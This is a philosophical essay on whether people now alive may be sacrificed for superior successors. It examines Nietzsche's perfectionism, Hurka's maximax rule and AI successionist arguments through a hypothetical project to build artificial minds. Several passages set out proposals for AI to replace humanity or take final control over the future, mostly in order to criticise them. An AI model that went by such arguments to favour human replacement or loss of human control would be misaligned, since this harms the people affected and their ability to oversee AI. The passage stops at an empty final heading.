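# Whether present people may be sacrificed for superior successors

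## The question and the acts it might permit

Some philosophers and writers hold that it can be right to override the interests of people now alive so that better beings can exist. Nietzsche wrote in the nineteenth century that humanity's only task is to produce great individuals. More recently, some people, whom critics and some supporters call successionists, have argued that advanced AI should inherit the future from humanity. The arguments differ a great deal, but all depend on what makes one being better than another and on what people may do to each other to achieve a good result.

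Suppose a government has learned how to build a million conscious artificial minds. They would understand more than any human being, enjoy their lives more, treat each other more kindly and last for centuries. Building them would require a river valley where nine thousand people live, for power and cooling, and a large share of public money for a generation. The engineers cannot rule out that the new minds will turn against the people who made them. May the government go ahead? If so, what may it do to the residents, the taxpayers and everyone else in its way?

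Successors are beings or populations, biological or artificial, that would take over humanity's place and resources and that their advocates claim are better than human beings in some respect. Replacement is a change after which successors exist and human beings are extinct or survive only in token numbers. It could happen by force, but *Eigenism* (2026), a paper on ethics for humans and AI together, points out that it could also happen while people stand by and economic forces erode human influence.

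### Four claims

A defender of the valley project might say simply that the new minds would be superior, so people should make room for them. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) sets out a version of this thought in order to reject it: once AI is "better, smarter, and more capable than human beings", standing in its way can look like parochial selfishness. The word "so" is doing a lot of work there. Anyone who wants to get from the superiority of the successors to bulldozers in the valley needs four claims:

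1. The successors would be better than human beings.
2. Their being better is a reason to create them.
3. That reason outweighs the interests of people now alive.
4. It is permissible to act on that reason without the consent of the people who bear the cost.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Suppose a couple could, with an expensive treatment, have a child healthier, cleverer and kinder than either of them. It does not follow that they have a moral reason to have the child. Many people think that a couple who stay childless let nobody down, because the child never exists. Suppose the couple do have a reason, but the only money for the treatment belongs to an aunt who needs it for an operation. Her need may well matter more. If the aunt were instead healthy and rich and would hardly miss the sum, while the child would gain a whole good life, then perhaps the reason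 to have the child would outweigh her interest in keeping the money. Even then, the couple may not take it without her consent.

That last step, from outweighing to acting without consent, divides two large families of moral theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialists as those who hold that whether an act is right depends only on consequences. The classical utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, counted only pleasure as good in itself and only pain as bad. They held that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad than any alternative, counting everyone's pleasures and pains equally.

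Defenders of rights-based ethics hold that people have claims against each other that a better outcome does not by itself cancel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes an influential version based on a right not to be used only as a means to good results without one's consent, which is a modern form of Kant's principle. The right covers a person's body, labour and talents. Some who believe in such limits think they can give way, especially where nothing else will avert a catastrophe. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, contrast this view with the Catholic teaching that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person.

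The standard test case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Transplant, concerns a surgeon with five patients who will die unless they get new organs. A sixth patient is healthy, and his organs could save all five. If the choice has no other effects, a consequentialist who judges acts one at a time must tell the surgeon to kill him. Almost everyone recoils at this, but they can still agree that five lives are a greater good than one. They would then accept the third claim and reject the fourth. Some consequentialists also deny that the surgeon may kill the patient, because they assess rules instead of single acts and argue that a rule allowing such killings would do more harm than good.

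In the third claim, "outweighs" compares only benefits and harms, so that the fourth can address rights and consent separately. One could instead weigh the healthy patient's right along with the benefits and harms, and say it is so heavy that the reason to save the five never outweighed it. The difference is mostly in how the considerations are classified.

Not every loss requires consent. Someone may open a bakery across the street from an existing one without the owner's permission, even if the competition ruins him. A defender of the valley project can therefore support the fourth claim by arguing either that the good at stake is large enough to override the residents' rights or that the residents never had a right to what they would lose.

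### Better in what respect

The first claim could mean at least six things: that successors would be more intelligent, more powerful, more excellent, happier, morally wiser, or of higher moral status. A being can be better in one of these respects and worse in another, as when a mathematical prodigy is miserable.

A thought experiment of Robert Nozick's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how happiness differs from excellence. People attached to an "experience machine" believe that they are winning Nobel prizes and seeing their friends, and they get as much pleasure as if it were true, but they have no friends there and achieve nothing. A hedonist, for whom pleasure is the only good, seems bound to say that they are doing as well as anyone could, though some hedonists reply that the pleasure worth having is pleasure in what is true. A perfectionist holds that excellence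 or achievement is good whether or not anyone enjoys or wants it, and that pleasure is not what makes a life good, so on that view their lives have gone badly. If the million minds in the valley turned out to be blissful dreamers, the government would have succeeded by the hedonist's standard but wasted the valley by the perfectionist's.

So it matters which sense of "superior" an author has in mind. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should let itself die out so that its resources can support artificial creatures with better lives, by which he means lives with higher well-being. Genius without well-being would not support his argument. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, wants AI systems to take over most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous, cleverer and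 quicker than people. Happiness is irrelevant to that argument, since an unhappy judge can be wise. Advocates of AI succession often appeal to several senses at once. Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes advocates who regard AI as the next step in cosmic evolution and also expect that AIs could become our moral superiors, though a being could easily be the first without being the second.

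| Sense of "better" | What it compares | Where an argument needs it |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | How well a being learns, reasons and plans | Handing decisions to AI, but only together with moral wisdom |
| More powerful | How far a being can get its way | Predictions that successors will prevail; it does not show that they should |
| More excellent | Achievement, enjoyed or not | Nietzsche's claim; judging a society by its best members |
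| Happier | How well a life goes for the one who lives it | Shiller's proposal; sacrifices now for a very large and happy future |
| Morally wiser | How well a being judges what is right and acts on it | Handing decisions to AI; part of the case for AI succession |
| Of higher moral status | How much a being's interests and rights count in themselves | The argument that superior beings have stronger moral claims |

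Only the last of these senses is directly about what anyone owes to whom. A neighbour who is cleverer, happier and kinder than you does not therefore have a claim to your house, and an argument that starts from one of the other five senses needs a further premise to establish such a claim. Some people accept that the successors would be superior in every ordinary way and still refuse to sacrifice present people for them. *Why I am not a successionist* bases its refusal on attachment to one's own kind, and rejects sterilizing or killing family members to make way for "smarter, kinder, happier people".

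### Six acts

"Sacrifice" covers both asking for volunteers and massacring people. There are six things people might do to present people for the sake of successors, and the valley project could involve any of them.

1. Asking people for willing help. The government advertises for engineers and donors, and offers to buy farms from anyone who cares to sell.
2. Taking their resources. It raises a tax for the project and orders the remaining farmers to sell.
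3. Exposing them to risk without consent. It switches on the new minds although the engineers see a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would kill people in the town downstream. Nobody has asked the town.
4. Bringing human births to an end. It persuades, pays or forces people to stop having children, so that the successors can have the land when the last generation dies.
5. Removing human control over the future. Parliament gives the successors the final say over all law and cannot take it back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the general form of this as humanity giving up its ability to set its own goals.
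6. Killing. Soldiers shoot the residents who will not leave.

An argument for one of these acts may fail to support the next because the facts that made the earlier act acceptable no longer hold. Asking donors wrongs nobody because they can refuse. Taxpayers cannot refuse, so a defender of the tax needs another justification, perhaps that the state can compensate them or that people already accept taxes for purposes they did not choose. Neither justification helps much in the case of the town downstream, where people would lose their lives and compensation would come too late. There the defender will probably point out that we impose small risks on strangers whenever we drive.

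That defence of risk does not carry over to killing, because the soldiers are trying to kill people, while an engineer who accepts a small chance of deaths in the town is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who treat intention as central to morality forbid intending the death of an innocent person even to prevent more such deaths, but they might justify merely risking a death by the deaths that the act prevents. Critics doubt that the distinction between intending and foreseeing a death can justify treating the two cases so differently. If the critics are right, the defender has to explain why imposing a large enough risk is any better than a shooting.

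The fourth and fifth acts raise different issues, because both can be done without killing anyone or taking anyone's property. How births end makes a great difference. If everyone freely decides to have no children, it is hard to point to a living person who has been wronged, whatever one thinks of the loss of humanity. If the government sterilizes people, it interferes with their bodies against their will. People who lose control over the future may still live long and comfortable lives, lacking only a say in what happens.

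The six acts therefore do not form a scale on which accepting one means accepting all those below it. Shiller favours ending human births, through generations that grow smaller or give way to artificial offspring, but says his proposal justifies neither forcing the change on existing people nor anyone's suicide. Bentham's Bulldog wants humans to stop making most of the important decisions, yet suggests a compromise in which they keep the solar system and "a big slice of resources". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction while remaining open to replacement by future digital species. It would be unfair to read a defence of killing into such views, but someone who condemns the killing has not thereby objected to replacement.

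People can also let a thing happen without doing it. Many deontologists (philosophers who hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they achieve) distinguish between holding a baby's head under water and failing to lift a baby out of a puddle. They think both are terrible, but that only the first is killing. Someone who draws this line might condemn a government that strips people of control by decree, but be less harsh on a generation that lets control slip away. Critics reply that letting someone die when you could easily save them is as blameworthy as killing them.

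### Reasons, permissions and duties

Even when it is clear which act an author has in mind, the conclusion may be that there is a reason to do it, that it is permitted, or that it is a duty. A reason counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed, and people can have strong reasons to do what they may not do. The surgeon in Transplant, for example, could save five patients by killing one person, but may not do so. A permission is the absence of a duty not to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights defines a "privilege" this way and gives the example of picking up a coin by the side of the road. You need no good reason to pick it up, and you do nothing wrong if you leave it there. A duty is more demanding, because whoever has one does wrong by not acting.

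If the government has only a reason to build in the valley, the residents' objections may defeat that reason. If it is permitted to build, it may also leave the valley alone. If it has a duty to build, leaving the valley alone is wrong, and presumably so is voting against the project in parliament.

Consequentialists who require the best available outcome hold that an act is either required or forbidden unless it ties with another for best, so if they judge the project best, they cannot call it optional. Some consequentialists require only a good enough outcome, which allows optional acts, though critics ask how anyone could set that level without being arbitrary. A rights-based theorist can say that a farmer who gives up her land for the successors does something admirable that nobody could have demanded of her.

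Shiller deliberately takes no position on whether humanity is obligated to replace itself. He calls doing so "the good and decent thing", but allows that people who go on having children may do nothing wrong.

Moreover, having a duty does not always mean that others may enforce it. A man may have a duty to visit his dying father, but the police may not drag him to the hospital. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some rights-based theorists think of all duties to help others this way. They accept that people have such duties, but think the right not to be coerced prevents others from enforcing them. On that view, a farmer in the valley might have a duty to sell, but the government would have no right to make her.

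## Nietzsche's claim that humanity exists to produce great individuals

The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) wrote in section 6 of *Schopenhauer as Educator* (1874) that mankind "must work continually at the production of individual great men" and has no other task. The essay is about what a young person can learn from the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer.

Nietzsche understands greatness as excellence, and happiness has little to do with it. He quotes with approval Schopenhauer's remark that a happy life is impossible and the best anyone can achieve is a heroic one.

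### The argument of 1874

Nietzsche did not write the section as a proof, but it contains an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. In any species of animal or plant, what counts is the higher individual, which is rarer, more powerful, more complex and more fruitful than the rest.
2. When a species is about to pass into a higher one, the goal of its evolution therefore lies in a few scattered individuals that favourable conditions happen to have produced. It does not lie in the mass of the species and their wellbeing, or in whichever members come last.
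3. The same is true of human beings, except that they can become aware of the goal.
4. So human beings ought to seek out and create the conditions in which great individuals arise.
5. Numbers do not settle questions of value.
6. A life gains its highest value and deepest significance by serving what is most valuable.
7. So your life gains most if you live for the rarest and most valuable individuals, and not for the majority, who are the least valuable taken one at a time.

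The first four steps concern what mankind should do, and the last three concern what a reader should do with his own life. In the fifth, Nietzsche answers an objection he expects from readers, that it is absurd for one person to exist for the sake of another. He observes that people will die for a state but balk at dying for an individual, and that they think anyone who must live for others should live for as many as possible. He replies that it is no less absurd to decide what is valuable by counting people.

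Nietzsche is partly right that numbers don't matter. They are irrelevant to how good a poem is, and a thousand competent sonnets do not add up to one of Shakespeare's. But his claim also requires numbers to be irrelevant to how much harm an act does, and they aren't. A thousand people with broken legs are a bigger problem than one, and a surgeon who can reach only one of two hospitals should go to the full one. Someone can think that Beethoven did more for music than every other composer in Vienna put together and still want the fire brigade to go to a crowded tenement before it goes to Beethoven's house.

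Nietzsche gives no argument for the sixth step. It implies that a nurse who spends forty years looking after unremarkable people has largely squandered her life, which is hard to believe. It is also hard to follow as advice, because people can fail to recognize the great individuals of their own time. Nietzsche himself complains that Schopenhauer had no readers for a long time. A young man of that period who resolved to live for the rarest of his contemporaries would very likely have chosen an admired professor whom nobody reads now.

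### Evolution without a goal

The comparison with animals and plants is even weaker. Evolution by natural selection has no goal. A trait spreads when creatures that have it leave more surviving offspring than those without it, and a species changes as a population over many generations. A magnificent individual that leaves no descendants contributes nothing to this change. Evolution also does not reliably favour the qualities on Nietzsche's list. Tapeworms, for example, descend from animals with guts but lost their own because they do better without them.

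Even if every species did strive towards its finest members, it would not follow that people ought to. The philosopher Brian Leiter notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy* (2004) that all living things obey the laws of physics, and that nothing follows from this about what is valuable.

In 1874 Nietzsche's picture of nature owed more to Schopenhauer than to Darwin. He writes that nature needs philosophers and artists to come to know itself, and saints to be redeemed from itself. He also admits that nature goes about this badly, shooting philosophers into mankind like arrows without taking aim, and usually missing. But if nature usually misses, nobody can learn its purpose by observing it, so Nietzsche has to assume the purpose he attributes to it.

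He later gave up this way of thinking about development. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887, essay II, section 12), he denies that the development of an organ or a custom is progress towards a goal.

The conclusion could be kept without the analogy. A rose breeder can aim for better roses whether or not they are the goal of evolution, and humanity could likewise decide to aim at producing great individuals. But someone would then have to show that great individuals are the goal most worth pursuing, which the analogy was supposed to do.

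In the second step, Nietzsche explicitly denies that the goal lies in those who come last in time. Advocates of AI succession therefore can't use this step to argue that AI deserves the future because it is the next stage of evolution. To be the goal, a later being would have to be great, and most later beings might not be.

### Within us and without us

In section 5, just before the argument about species, Nietzsche gives everyone the single task of promoting "the philosopher, the artist and the saint within us and without us". The words "within us" imply that the philosopher may be a possibility in you, so working for great individuals includes working on yourself.

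The saint is a surprising member of the trio for anyone who knows Nietzsche as an opponent of pity. Nietzsche describes the saint as a person whose ego has melted away and who feels at one with all living things. Such a person seems unlikely to accept a monastery built by slaves. Nietzsche thinks that everyone has moments of kinship with the saint, and that culture requires us to fight whatever stops us from becoming such people ourselves. His believer in culture sees something higher than himself, asks everyone to help him reach it, and promises the same help to others who are struggling.

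In Section 4, Nietzsche rebukes people who think of themselves as material for something bigger. He holds that anyone who sees himself as merely a "point in the evolution of a race", or a stage in the growth of some state or science, has missed what existence had to teach him and must start again. This is in tension with Section 6, where he wants the young to regard themselves as failed works of nature and to serve nature so that it may do better one day.

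The two passages can probably be reconciled. In section 4 Nietzsche attacks people who hide behind a large process to avoid asking what their own lives are for. Asked why they live, they proudly answer, "to become good citizens, scholars or statesmen." Someone who has faced the question and chosen to serve a genius has at least answered it. But if this reading is right, serving a genius escapes his criticism only because the person chose it, and nobody can make that choice for someone else. A planner who tells a farmer in the valley that she is a stepping stone to better minds is asking her to see her life in the way Nietzsche condemns.

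One line in section 4 seems to support sacrificing others. Nietzsche writes that the truthful person "may not spare men or things", though he suffers when they suffer. In context, the harm comes from telling people truths they would rather not hear, which is harsh but doesn't force them to serve anyone, and the truth-teller offers himself as the first sacrifice.

### From one's own life to other people's

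When Nietzsche was too ill to write, his devoted friend Heinrich Köselitz took dictation for him. Köselitz gave up some of his own time for someone he thought greater than himself, which can be called first-person sacrifice. If the police had forced him to do this, whoever sent them would have been sacrificing part of Köselitz's life for Nietzsche's sake. That would be third-person sacrifice.

The conclusion of the 1874 argument is only about how you can give your own life the most significance. To justify sending the police, one would also need to show that the gain to culture outweighs Köselitz's interests, and that it is permissible to act on this without his consent. Nietzsche argues for neither claim in *Schopenhauer as Educator*, though elsewhere he comes close to asserting both.

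The earliest of the harsher texts, *The Greek State*, predates the gentler essay. Nietzsche wrote it in 1871–72 and left it unpublished. He argues that great art needs people with leisure, and that they can have leisure only if the majority work harder than their own needs require. He thinks the majority would not agree to this and, if left to decide, would let compassion and the wish for equal shares destroy culture, so the state has to hold them in place like an "iron clamp". He calls it a "cruel-sounding truth" that "slavery belongs to the essence of a culture", and says the misery of people who toil must increase so that a small number can produce art.

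Nietzsche then denies that human beings as such have dignity, rights or duties. He says a person has dignity only as a tool of genius, whether or not the person is conscious of being one. People can't volunteer for a role they don't know they have, so his argument no longer depends on consent.

The economic premise that great art depends on slavery looks weak. The town of Leipzig paid Bach wages, and a city with washing machines can free more hours for music than Athens could with slaves. Nietzsche's evidence is that the Greeks kept slaves and fought constantly, and that nobody since has matched their art. But other societies did both without producing a dramatist comparable to Sophocles.

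In *Nietzsche's Early Perfectionism*, Church (2024) describes how "aristocratic" readers take the piece as plain evidence that Nietzsche's ideal requires an aristocratic politics. Church disputes this, arguing that Nietzsche was attacking liberal culture, not liberal institutions, and that he wanted modern substitutes for slavery and war. Church may be right about what Nietzsche hoped for in nineteenth-century Germany, but Nietzsche still denies that people as such have rights, which would remove the main objection to slavery and to any substitute for it.

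*Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, which began to appear in 1883, returns to the idea of sacrificing oneself. The prophet Zarathustra tells a crowd in a market square that human beings are something to overcome, and that they will look to the overman, a higher kind of being, as apes look to them. He compares a human being to a rope between animal and overman, and says that what is great in human beings is that they are a bridge and not a goal. This is much closer to seeing one's life as a point in the evolution of a race than Nietzsche would have allowed in 1874. But the people Zarathustra says he loves sacrifice themselves to the earth so that it may one day belong to the overman, or work and invent to build him a house, and he does not praise anyone for making others do so.

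In section 257 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Nietzsche writes that aristocratic societies have produced every improvement of the human type, and that such societies need slavery "in some sense or other". In section 258 he writes that a healthy aristocracy feels no guilt about "the sacrifice of untold human beings", whom it has to turn into slaves and tools for its own benefit.

A year later, in the section of the *Genealogy* where he denies that development has a goal, Nietzsche writes that one can measure an advance by how much people had to sacrifice to it. He says that sacrificing humanity as a mass so that a single stronger species of man could thrive *would* be an advance. He makes this remark in passing while discussing how practices such as punishment change their purposes, and he is describing what would count as progress rather than proposing a policy. Still, of all these passages,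 this one comes closest to endorsing replacement.

Nietzsche would have said that the comfortable majority were already sacrificing great people who might have existed. In the preface to the *Genealogy* he asks whether ordinary morality is a drug through which "the present lived at the expense of the future". The difficulty is that a genius whom morality prevented from being born never existed to lose anything, whereas the slaves of *Beyond Good and Evil* exist and can suffer from what others do to them.

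### Whether the servants gain

Huddleston (2014), in *Consecration to Culture*, attributes to Nietzsche the view that most people do best for themselves by serving. This is a stranger view than the defence one might expect, that their sacrifice is terrible but worth it.

People can be wrong about their own interests. A man may want to spend his life drunk even if that isn't good for him. On one reading, Nietzsche thinks most people make this kind of mistake when they pursue comfort and safety, because a human life goes best when it contributes to a great culture.

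Second, on Huddleston's reading, Nietzsche thinks people earn dignity by what they do, some more than others, and most of them by serving as means. He would rather be a serf working on Chartres cathedral, or the person who sweeps Beethoven's floor, than be comfortable and free in a culture that produces nothing great. Christians and followers of Kant hold instead that everyone has equal dignity just by being human, and that this limits how others may use them.

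If that were true, third-person sacrifice would hardly be sacrifice, because the aristocrat who conscripts the serf would be benefiting him. Huddleston is mainly explaining Nietzsche's view here rather than endorsing it, and he grants that it may leave us unsettled. He also points to a passage in *The Antichrist* where Nietzsche says that the exceptional person has a duty to treat the mediocre more tenderly than he treats himself.

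It is easy to accept that a mason who loved his cathedral had a better life than many idle people, but harder to accept this of a man in chains who thinks the cathedral is a waste of stone. In *Schopenhauer as Educator*, the lesser talents who assist a genius come to *feel* that their lives have a duty and a goal, and the man in chains does not. Huddleston's Nietzsche can answer that the feeling is unnecessary, since people may not know what gives their lives significance. But then nothing the man could say about his own life would count as evidence against the people who chained him, which should make us suspicious of the theory.

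The defence also covers fewer people than it seems to, because it applies only to those who serve the project. A mason who falls from a cathedral's scaffolding has died in its service, but a peasant whom soldiers kill because his hut stands on the site has not. Most of the valley's residents are like the peasant, since the government wants their land and has no use for them as servants.

### What did he mean?

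Scholars have argued for half a century over whether the 1874 essay is elitist. The political philosopher John Rawls started the dispute in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he cited Nietzsche as an extreme example of the view that a society should arrange its institutions to maximize excellence in art, science and culture. As evidence, he joined Nietzsche's sentence about mankind's only task to Nietzsche's later question about how your life can have the highest value. According to *Nietzsche's cultural elitism* (Rowthorn, 2017), several later writers on perfectionism copied the passage straight from Rawls.

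In 1990 the American philosopher Stanley Cavell replied with an egalitarian reading, drawing on the work of his student James Conant, who published a longer version in 2001. In the translation that Rawls used, Nietzsche tells us to live for the most valuable "specimens". Conant prefers "exemplars" for the German *Exemplare*, as does R. J. Hollingdale in his translation. Museum specimens can represent different kinds of thing, such as ravens and hummingbirds, so the word suggests that great people are a different kind from the rest of us. An exemplar is one of our own kind who has developed what we all have, and whose example we can follow. On this reading, living for exemplars means letting them draw you towards your own better self.

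Conant makes a similar claim about genius. Nietzsche opens the essay by calling every person "a unique miracle", and deplores the man "who has evaded his genius". If everyone has a genius in this sense, trying to concentrate it in a few people is pointless, because it is already "perfectly distributed". Conant finds support in *Human, All Too Human*, a slightly later book, where Nietzsche mocks people who call great artists miraculously gifted. He says they do it out of vanity, since nobody can blame them for failing to match a miracle.

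Rowthorn counts thirty-three uses of the word "genius" in Nietzsche's essay. Eighteen refer to a particular person, as in "the genius". The rest refer to a quality, but he thinks only the one about evading one's genius can easily be read as meaning something everybody has. The count is good evidence against Conant's claim that Nietzsche cared about *no* other sort of genius. It is weaker evidence about the essay as a whole, because a theme an author announces on the first page can matter more than a word he repeats later.

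Rowthorn's better evidence is the passage about second- and third-rate talents, whose lives gain significance when they help prepare for the birth of a genius and the ripening of his work. These people are hard to read as parts of a single self. The word "exemplar" doesn't settle much either. A gifted singer is an exemplar in Conant's sense because she has more of an ability that most people have to some degree, but one can still think that a conservatory should give her its best teacher.

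He adds an argument that does not depend on some people being more talented than others. Suppose a society has a million people, all with the same chance of greatness, and £1 million to spend. It could give everyone £1 or give ten people £100,000 each. If the second plan would produce more greatness, then someone who wants more of it has a reason to create an elite, even one picked at random. Believing in equal potential therefore does not rule out elitism. But the argument doesn't show that concentrating money always works, since the society might get more great writers by spending the million on a public library than on ten stipends.

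Rowthorn agrees with Rawls up to this point but disagrees with him about force. The people who serve genius in *Schopenhauer as Educator* do so because it gives their lives meaning, and Nietzsche wants to protect culture *from* the state. In the essay, Nietzsche compares the state's support for culture to partly damming a forest river to drive a mill. The state releases only as much energy as serves its own institutions, and the river's full force would endanger the mill. Rowthorn concludes that Nietzsche was a "cultural elitist" whose elite depends on willing support, and that Rawls was wrong to see a threat to justice.

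He concedes, however, that Nietzsche's objection to the state was probably practical. This concession weakens his own conclusion, because Nietzsche might have approved if states really could compel people to serve culture.

On this reading, a willing servant is safe from coercion only as long as force would not work. *The Greek State* is also awkward for Rowthorn, because in it, only two or three years earlier, Nietzsche had given the state the role of forcing people to serve.

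Rawls's reading has its own problem in section 7 of the essay, where Nietzsche writes that artists create for the good of other people, and that philosophers and artists "ought to strike home at everybody". He regrets that so few people benefit, which he would have no reason to do if he thought that only the great mattered.

Lorenzini (2024) argues in *Nietzsche's Genealogical Perfectionism* that scholars see Nietzsche's ideal as merely individualistic because they concentrate almost entirely on *Schopenhauer as Educator*. He finds in the *Genealogy* a perfectionism concerned with making a "we". Any such reading has to account for the remark about sacrificing humanity as a mass, which leaves most people out of the "we" that benefits.

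### Whether greatness is really worth more

All these readers are asking what Nietzsche valued, which is a separate question from whether he thought everyone else *ought* to value it. Leiter argues that he did not. On Leiter's account, Nietzsche was an anti-realist about value, meaning he thought there were no facts about what is valuable. He preferred Goethe and Beethoven to the contented majority, and rejected ordinary morality because it held such people back, but he claimed no special authority for this preference.

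Others read him as a realist who grounded value in power. They point to notes in which he writes that life is will to power and that nothing in life has value except the degree of power. Leiter compares this with John Stuart Mill's argument that happiness is desirable because people desire it. If people hear a sound, it is audible, but their desiring a thing does not show that it is desirable, because "desirable" means that they *ought* to desire it. Similarly, even if all living things sought power, that would not show that power was worth having.

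If Leiter is right, the argument for sacrificing people to greatness loses most of its force against anyone who does not already share Nietzsche's taste. An opera lover may care more about opera than about hospitals, but that gives the patients no reason to give up their beds. However, an anti-realist also denies that the patients' right to the beds is a fact, so he can't show that the opera lover is mistaken. The patients are protected because most people, and the police, happen to be on their side.

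Leiter's account fits the later books better than the 1874 essay, in which nature has a "metaphysical goal" and the young can learn what it is. Leiter also denies that Nietzsche had a political philosophy. He thinks Nietzsche wanted to free potentially great people from the false belief that ordinary morality was good for them, and had no plan for transforming society.

### What each reading permits

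The table takes each reading as given and sets aside Leiter's doubts. Rawls's column shows what the view he found in Nietzsche would permit, though Rawls rejected that view.

| Act | Cavell and Conant | Rowthorn | Rawls | The harsher texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for willing help | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Taking resources | No support | No, while the state would misuse them | Yes | Yes, including labour |
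| Exposing people to risk without consent | No support | No support | Yes, if it raises the highest achievements | Yes |
| Ending human births | No support | No support | Only if greatness no longer needs them | Perhaps, in the *Genealogy* |
| Removing human control over the future | No support | No support | Yes, if it raises the highest achievements | From most people, in favour of an elite |
| Killing | No support | No support | Nothing in the aim rules it out | In war, and perhaps in the *Genealogy* |

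On Cavell and Conant's reading, Nietzsche tells you to cultivate yourself. This doesn't support sacrificing other people, but it doesn't prohibit it either. Someone could follow the advice and still rob his neighbours, though the advice would give him no reason to.

Slavery, the form of sacrifice Nietzsche discusses most, does not match any single act. A master takes a slave's labour and his control over his own life, but wants the slave alive and usually wants him to have children. The killing Nietzsche defends in *The Greek State* is killing in war, which he calls as necessary to the state as the slave is to society.

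Ending human births fits Nietzsche's outlook worst. Every great individual he admired had human parents, and he thought most of nature's attempts to produce such people were wasted, so he had reason to want many more births. The exception is the stronger species in the *Genealogy*. If that species could produce its own great individuals like Goethe, humanity would no longer be needed to produce them, and nothing in that passage gives the rest of humanity any other claim to continue.

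## Judging a society by its best members, and whether the rule reaches machines

The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues in *Nietzsche como um filósofo perfeccionista* (2022, first published in English in 2007) that Nietzsche relied on one rule for ranking societies from his earliest books to his last, though he never wrote it down. Under this rule, which Hurka calls maximax, a society is as good as its few most excellent members, and how everyone else does makes no difference. Hurka chose the name to contrast with Rawls's "maximin", the principle that society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible.

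Hurka also reads Nietzsche as a consequentialist, because Nietzsche accepts no prohibitions against acts that have the best result. If so, someone who defends the valley project by maximax needs no separate argument for acting without the residents' consent, since nothing could make an act wrong if it would raise the highest excellence. Everyone also has the same goal, which the best people pursue mainly by developing themselves, holding back only for their equals, and which the rest pursue by sacrificing themselves for the best.

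### A hundred people and a machine

Suppose we could measure excellence on a single scale, and "the few best" meant one person. In one society, a hundred people each have an excellence of 10. They play in decent string quartets and do useful, unremarkable research. In another, one woman reaches 50 and writes the greatest music anyone has heard, while the other ninety-nine are at 2 because they spend their lives copying out her parts and cooking her meals.

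| Society | Total | Average | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people at 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| One person at 50, 99 at 2 | 248 | 2.48 | 50 |
| A machine at 500 and 100 people at 10 | 1,500 | About 14.9 | 500 |
| A machine at 500 and nobody else | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The society of amateurs is better by total and by average, but the composer's society is better by maximax. Total and average agree here only because both societies have a hundred members. If a person with an excellence of 5 joined the amateurs, their total would rise to 1,005 and their average would fall to about 9.95. Their best member would still be at 10, so their ranking by maximax would not change.

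Suppose the amateurs build a machine with an excellence of 500 and then all die. The best member of their society is still at 500, so maximax ranks this outcome equal to one in which they live. Someone who goes by the total would count their deaths as a loss of 1,000. Someone who goes by the average would be even more dangerous to them than a follower of maximax, because their deaths would raise the average from about 15 to 500.

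The indifference disappears once the people affect the machine at all. If it does its best work with human colleagues, or needs people to mend its cooling pumps, losing them would lower the peak, so maximax requires keeping as many as it needs. But if solar panels on their farmland would raise the machine to 501, maximax requires clearing the farms. The composer would fare no better than the amateurs. Her whole society existed for her sake when her 50 was the peak, but her 50 no longer counts because the machine is far above it.

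Hurka considers a variant with a tie-breaker, which he calls lexical maximax. Society first makes its best members as excellent as it can, and when it can do no more for them, it turns to the next best, and so on down. The machine at 500 takes the top place with or without the amateurs. In second place, the world with the amateurs has a person at 10 and the other world has nobody. If an empty place counts as zero, the world with the amateurs is better. The same reasoning applies down to the hundredth person, so everyone stays.

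This protects people only in an exact tie, so the solar panels would still win. It also doesn't require the next best to be human. If the farmland could support a second machine with an excellence of 11, a world with two machines at 500 and 11 would rank above a world with one machine at 500 and a hundred people at 10. Hurka also thinks the tie-breaker is less faithful to Nietzsche, who seems to give no value to what lesser people achieve.

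### Why the best might matter most

In *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014), Hurka points out that nobody finds it appealing to make the happiest members of a society as happy as possible. If one man is blissful and his neighbours are miserable, making him happier seems a poor use of effort. But when we judge excellence, we admire ancient Athens for Sophocles and hardly care how well the average Athenian wrote.

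Hurka finds a similar contrast in how far we ought to pursue each good. Once people are reasonably content, nobody has a duty to make them ecstatic. But a Bach who reached a respectable standard with little effort and then stopped would have wasted his gifts. Hurka notes that the Olympic motto likewise calls for "faster, higher, stronger" rather than a reasonable level of each.

The example of Bach shows that a person with great talent should develop it fully, but not that a village organist's progress is worthless, as maximax implies. Maximax also ranks a society with one person at 51 and ninety-nine at 2 above a society with one person at 50 and ninety-nine at 49, even though the first has ninety-nine fewer near-geniuses and its best member is barely better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) raises a similar problem for views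 that give the best things absolute priority. Seeing a Picasso may be better than seeing a Braque, but it isn't infinitely better.

A less extreme view, which the encyclopedia calls prioritarian perfectionism, counts everyone's excellence but gives extra weight to greater excellence. How much this helps ordinary people depends on the weighting. If we square each person's score before adding, the amateurs beat the composer's society by 10,000 to 2,896, but if we cube the scores instead, the composer's society wins by 125,792 to 100,000.

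Giving extra weight to greatness becomes alarming when the gap is as large as that between the amateurs and the machine. If scores are squared, the solar panels would have to raise the machine's score by about ten points to justify losing all hundred people. If scores are cubed, raising it by a single point adds 751,501 to the total, more than seven times what the hundred people contribute together. Someone could therefore reject maximax and insist that every person counts, but still be committed to clearing the farms.

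### Rawls's objection

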